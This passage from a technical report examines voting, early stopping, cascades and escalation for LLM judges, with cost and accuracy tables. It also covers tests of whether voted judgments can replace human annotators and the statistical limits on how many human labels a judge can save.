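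Early stopping can use far fewer samples than a large fixed N. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) used a similar Bayesian rule with GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems. An average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. For judging, the closest evidence is Vardasbi and colleagues' result that an average of three to nine calls can match 24.

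### Why a 3–0 stop is not a 5–0 vote

Early stopping preserves the label but changes the vote share, so a vote-share threshold that decides which items to judge can select different items. The invented 100-item example from the first section had 40 items with a 5–0 vote, 20 with a 4–1 vote and 40 with a 3–2 vote. If the votes arrive in random order, the first three agree on all the 5–0 items, two-fifths of the 4–1 items and a tenth of the 3–2 items. Stopping at three matching votes therefore gives 52 items a vote share of 1, instead of 40. Human agreement is 86% on these 52 items, compared with 90% on the 5–0 items.

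That difference is enough to miss an agreement target. In the 500-item version of the example, the 5–0 group passed the test for 85% agreement. The 3–0 group would fail, with about 37 disagreements among 260 items, because the test allows only 36 even among 300. The user therefore has to set the threshold on calibration items judged with the same stopping rule, maximum N and sequence of answer orders.

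A user who wants to accept only 5–0 votes can stop voting on an item at the first disagreement, since the item can no longer qualify. This accepts the same items as casting all five votes but uses fewer calls, especially on doubtful items. An item takes 2.9 calls on average when the judge splits 50–50 and 4.2 when it gives its usual verdict 90% of the time.

### Votes, better prompts and larger models

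Lail and Markham compared the cost of several ways to improve a judge on RewardBench 2, with reasoning turned off. One vote here means one score for each of a question's four answers. They requested all the scores for an answer in one call, so they paid for the input once. Eight votes from GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as one.

In this table, a cost of 1 is the cost of one vote from GPT-5.4. Lail and Markham report the costs for eight votes. The other costs are calculated from the token prices, assuming each extra vote adds the same amount of output.

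| N | GPT-5.4: accuracy | Cost | GPT-5.4 mini: accuracy | Cost | GPT-5.4 nano: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 | 64.8% | 0.26 | 52.3% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 77.3% | 1.6 | 73.0% | 0.40 | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 2.1 | 74.8% | 0.53 | 65.4% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 3.3 | 77.1% | 0.80 | 69.6% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 | 79.2% | 1.2 | 71.4% | 0.40 |

All three models reach about 70% of their total gain by the third vote. Three votes from the mini model beat one vote from the full model at about half the cost. But all these gains would shrink if ties were settled by a coin flip instead of counted as errors.

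Adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt was cheaper still. Lail and Markham wrote one for each category of question, such as whether the steps in a mathematical argument are correct. With one vote from GPT-5.4, the criteria raised accuracy by 3.0 points and the cost by about 0.1. A second vote added 5.6 points but cost almost six times as much as the criteria. With eight votes, the criteria still added 2.1 points.

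The same sentence can make another judge less accurate. The mathematics criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% with one vote, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight votes, it lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3%. There are only 183 mathematics questions, but a drop that large is a good reason to test a new criterion on labelled items before using it.

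The best overall result was 85.8%, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with criteria and eight votes, at a cost of 1.3. Lail and Markham describe this as a gain of 13.5 points, but their baseline is a single vote from a different model, Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 throughout, criteria and eight votes raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.6%, a gain of 11.9 points for 5.3 times the cost. Much of the advantage of the 85.8% setup comes from Haiku itself, which is cheap and scored 84.8% with eight votes and no criteria.

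Escalating uncertain cases to a larger model was less cost-effective. One version used the variation in the mini model's scores to decide how many votes to request from the full model, and reached 74.9% accuracy at a cost of 1.6. Eight votes from the mini model alone were more accurate and cost less.

This setup was difficult for escalation. Variation in scores predicted errors only weakly (AUROC 0.60), and measuring it took eight mini-model votes, which already cost more than one full-model vote. Lail and Markham also escalated individual answers instead of whole questions, and rescoring one answer out of four rarely changed the winner.

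### Escalation with a much cheaper first judge

Li and colleagues had more success with JEV, the rubric classifier from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. It returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, about 1/277 of the price of GPT-6 Astra, so it was worth trying first on almost any item it could settle. Its confidence was also more informative, with an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons where one answer is objectively correct.

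In their cascade, JEV judges each pair in both orders. If the average probability of its preferred answer is at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 decides. The researchers set the threshold on 96 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,610 others:

| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
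| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

Escalation improved accuracy far more than an extra vote did. Calling JEV a second time with the answers swapped raised overall accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sending the uncertain pairs to GPT-6 raised it to 93.4%.

These results combine verdicts collected separately. The researchers then ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets where JEV was weak, after choosing a threshold for each set from 100 labelled pairs. JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The cascade and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%, but the cascade sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. The median time per pair was 1.87 seconds with the cascade and 1.91 seconds with GPT-6 alone. In an earlier live run on easier pairs, the cascade had cut the median from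 2.10 seconds to 0.27.

GPT-6 is an expensive baseline. On the benchmark items that Li and colleagues pooled, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% against GPT-6's 90.0%, at half the price. A user could therefore have saved more by switching models than the cascade saved on the two new sets. Doing both is also possible, and JEV followed by GPT-5.6 scored 91.2% at 17% of GPT-6's cost, although the researchers chose that threshold using the same items they scored.

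Choosing the threshold is the risky step. Li and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that keeps the cascade within two points of the stronger judge. When they relied on the measured difference alone, 40–50% of simulated thresholds lost more than two points on the remaining pairs. With roughly 100 labels, requiring the lower end of a 95% confidence bound to stay within two points cut this share to about 5%. The mix of labels also matters. A threshold for GPT-5.6 lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench when the sample used to choose it included only 32 JudgeBench pairs.

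A cascade also can't correct an error that the first judge makes confidently. Li and colleagues cite the finding that cheap language models repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives about 50% as the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies still repeated 95%. With the cheap models as the second judge, cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with a threshold chosen on the test items. In the main runs, though, a cascade could match the best language model on seven of nine datasets for less than half its cost.

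On the 2,332 items where JEV was completely confident, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two. Paying GPT-6 to check those items would have changed almost nothing, and it would not have fixed the roughly 2% that both got wrong by the benchmark's labels. GPT-6 did correct 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, most of them on pairs where JEV was unsure.

JEV's confidence is less useful when the worse answer is written more elaborately. On such pairs its AUROC fell to 0.76, and a cascade with the 0.9 threshold scored a point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed the gap but sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

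## Whether voted judgments can replace human annotators

Every threshold and cascade described so far depended on some human labels. People who hope to do without them may be claiming that a majority vote matches the human majority as well as one person does, that the judge's votes split the way people's labels do, or that voting makes human labels unnecessary. Each claim needs different evidence, and a judge can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

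### Matching the human majority as well as one person

A judge that agrees with the human majority on 80% of items may be good or bad, depending on how often one person agrees with it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a pass/fail test. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For labels such as A or B, it works like this:

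1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Items where they do equally well count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε.
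5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much money and effort the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose the judge does better than one annotator on 10 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 85% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The judge wins this comparison with ε at 0.2 (p ≈ 0.002) but not with ε at 0.1 (p ≈ 0.16). The same verdicts can therefore pass against experts, where ε is 0.2, and fail against crowd workers, where it is 0.1. Passing means that the judge is not much worse than a person, with ε as the allowance for what the judge saves. When Calderon and colleagues set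 ε below 0.05, all four models they checked failed on nine of ten datasets.

With the recommended allowances and no examples in the prompt, none of six models passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, but nearly all passed on four other datasets. Majority votes across models and prompts helped little. In a smaller comparison, they passed on only one of five datasets, and several single judges passed on that one too. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped more, allowing three single judges to pass on SummEval.

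The test also needs many labels from each annotator. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate ten pairs each, which left the individual comparisons too weak to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave each label. It repeatedly draws several human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks how much agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of the tested combinations passed with a standard chain-of-thought prompt, and 47% with the best prompt for each.

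*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models can match individual people. The three researchers and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. On the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61, and alpha between a model and a person was 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except Mistral-7B. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and alpha between those same models and a person was 0.29 to 0.44. The researchers had no training round and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably set a higher standard.

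Compared with the average agreement between one model and one person, using the majority vote of the models raised alpha by 0.07, and using that of the people raised it by 0.08. Nakamura and colleagues take these similar gains as a sign that pooling removes some individual variation in both groups. But it took 13 models to gain about as much as three people did. This could be because the models share errors, as in Kohli's panel, or because they vary less to begin with and so gain less from pooling.

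A judge's score rises when researchers pool the human labels, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* how this can make a judge appear better than people. Studies often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label to the agreement between individual people, which gives the judge a less noisy target than the people have.

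One of their datasets contains 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the 200 messages where the ratings differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating had an alpha of 0.63, while the people's agreement with each other had an alpha of 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each person with the pooled rating of the other five, the people's alpha was 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 could be due to chance.

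Selecting items on which people disagree also makes the judge look better. On code summaries where three people all gave different ratings for content, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat them by 0.43, even with pooled targets for both sides. He and colleagues then put one of the people in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. People agree poorly on items selected because they disagreed, so anyone who played no part in the selection looks better.

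Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the comparable human baseline in all nine comparisons, though two of the gaps were small or could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on these results, and neither did SE-Jury, which pools verdicts from several judging strategies. With GPT-5.4 mini, SE-Jury scored 0.46 on code readability, about as well as a person (0.40), but 0.15 and −0.04 on the two ratings of commit messages, where a person scored 0.65 and 0.78. A vote can match one person on some tasks, but this has to be tested for each task.

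### Whether split votes mirror human disagreement

A judge can do well on the alternative annotator test even if its votes don't show where people disagree. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as A or B, the ideal judge always returns the majority label. Five votes from such a judge would split 5–0 even on an item that split human annotators 3–2.

Some evidence links an LLM judge's low confidence to human disagreement. People agreed with one another less on the items that Jung and colleagues' cascade skipped (81.5% on average) than on those it judged (90.2%). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸).

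But the two groups differ by only about half a standard deviation, so they overlap heavily. The 81.5% is also higher than chance would produce. If people had no shared preference on the skipped items, three to five random labels per item would give an average majority of 69% to 75%. People must therefore have leaned clearly one way on many skipped items, and the judges were unsure about those for some reason other than disagreement among people.

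This check also does not show that the votes reflect who disagrees and why. Suppose ten people split 6–4 over two explanations because four are beginners who want more detail. A judge's votes could also split 6–4 because of random sampling, but the four minority votes would not represent beginners. Simulated annotators are meant to capture differences between people, but most of their improvement in calibration remained when the labels in the prompts were random.

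Disagreement between different models is a fairly good sign that people will disagree too. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, two models gave different labels about 8% to 9% of the time on texts where all three people agreed, and 26% to 27% of the time where the people split. These figures are converted from the study's measure of disagreement. The pattern also held for specialists. Five political scientists labelled texts from two of the studies, and those working on the same study agreed 93% of the time on the texts that divided the models least and 60% of the time on those that divided them most.

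Repeated votes from one model are a less dependable sign of human agreement. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times per text at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people disagreed about and 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten matching votes from Gemma are therefore almost no evidence of whether people would agree.

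Reasoning may make LLMs worse at predicting how much human annotators disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) studied models trained to reason with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These models predicted the majority label better than the proportion of people who disagree, and this kind of reasoning significantly harmed predictions of disagreement on the items where people varied most. This is consistent with how LLM judges tend to give near-certain verdicts after reasoning.

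Omar and colleagues' test compares a judge with a typical member of the whole annotator pool, so they warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. This makes the test insufficient for a user who cares about particular groups. They suggest running it separately for each group, which requires several human labels per item from every group.

### How many human labels a judge can save

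Many users want an accurate average, such as the share of questions a new model answers correctly. If the judge is biased, the average of its verdicts will be too, but a small random sample of human labels can correct this:

estimate = average judge score on many items + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled items

This correction is called prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels it can save when each score is 0 or 1. The answer depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores for the model under evaluation. With the judge's help, each human label is worth at most

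1 / (1 − r²)

labels used alone. They prove that no unbiased method can do better using only these scores, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

They then consider a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates, by which they mean that it agrees with the human scores no more often than the model succeeds at its task. In that case r² is at most ½, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most two labels used without it. A user who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

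The saving is usually less than one half. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge correctly marks 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Then r² is 0.26, and the user needs about 735 labels instead of 1,000. Even if all the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers, the best case at this accuracy, the user still needs 625. The saving approaches one half only when the model is almost always right.

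Taking more votes does not avoid this limit, because a majority label is also a score of 0 or 1. Voting can help only by making the judge's scores correlate better with the human ones. Dorner and colleagues also extend the factor-of-two limit to scores between 0 and 1, which would include vote shares, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy. In their tests with binary scores on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

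The limit does not apply if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if the judge is much better than the model it evaluates. For example, checking whether a report cites a particular source is much easier than writing the report. In such cases, a judge could save far more than half the labels.

The correction matters even when the judge usually agrees with people. A judge that agrees 95% of the time can still misstate a system's score by five points in either direction, and in the worst case it could reverse the order of two systems almost ten points apart. This can happen when a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, because it then marks down a better model whenever that model is right and the judge is wrong.

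Abstention can add its own bias, as Dorner and colleagues point out in discussing Jung and colleagues' method. If the judge skips more of the items on which one chatbot does well, that chatbot's average on the remaining items will be too low, even if agreement on those items reaches 85%.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the study of 23 pairs of systems mentioned earlier, tests current judges. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, though they later dropped one judge and changed the voting rule. Five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in both answer orders. The table counts the pairs of systems for which samples of up to 100 verdicts, drawn from different comparisons, never reliably favoured the system people preferred.

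| Judge | Pairs where the verdicts never reliably matched people |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16 |
| Majority of all five | 3 |

The majority did worse than its two best members. Agreement between those two did not guarantee a correct result either, because both favoured the wrong system on the same pair.

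Some of these failures may occur because the judge's preference between two systems is too small for 100 verdicts to detect reliably. More verdicts would help in those cases, but not where the judge favors the wrong system. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results. Each comparison had one user's vote, so the study measures agreement with users' preferences, and users don't always prefer the more correct answer.

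### The case for replacement

The strongest argument for using judges alone is that they are cheap and can be very consistent. The judge-swap researchers paid about $157 for 60,000 verdicts, so judging a comparison in both orders cost about half a cent on average, a hundredth of the 50 cents estimated earlier for a human label. When they ran 500 comparisons three times each, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the same result all three times for every comparison.

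Clear criteria strengthen the case for replacing human annotators. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study with more explicit rules, alpha between the three human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between several models and these annotators reached 0.54 to 0.64. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 grading criteria.

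The human annotators realistically available may also be worse than a careful expert. Nakamura and colleagues gave the same instructions to 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three researchers less than recent models did. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a human label should not automatically override a model's when the two disagree, because the text or the instructions may allow both answers. This is a good argument for classification with written rules, but a weaker one for chatbot preferences, where the aim is to find out what people like, which no set of rules can settle without asking them.

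Despite the low price and consistency of LLM judges, users still need to choose the right one. In the grading study, only 42% of combinations passed. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some may have passed by luck, and finding a good one required human grades.

Consistency is also a disadvantage when the judge is biased. Compared with human voters, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems over other companies' systems by 17 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, was biased against them by 14 points. A user could not have predicted both results from knowing that Anthropic made the judges, and repeating the calls would have reproduced each bias.

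Clearer criteria reduce the number of contested items but rarely eliminate them. For those that remain, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label. If 30 of 100 texts clearly meet a definition and another 10 could go either way, the reported share is 30% to 40%. Disagreement between models can help find the ambiguous texts, but people still check a random sample, because models can agree on a text that allows two readings. If such texts are missed, the reported range will be too narrow.
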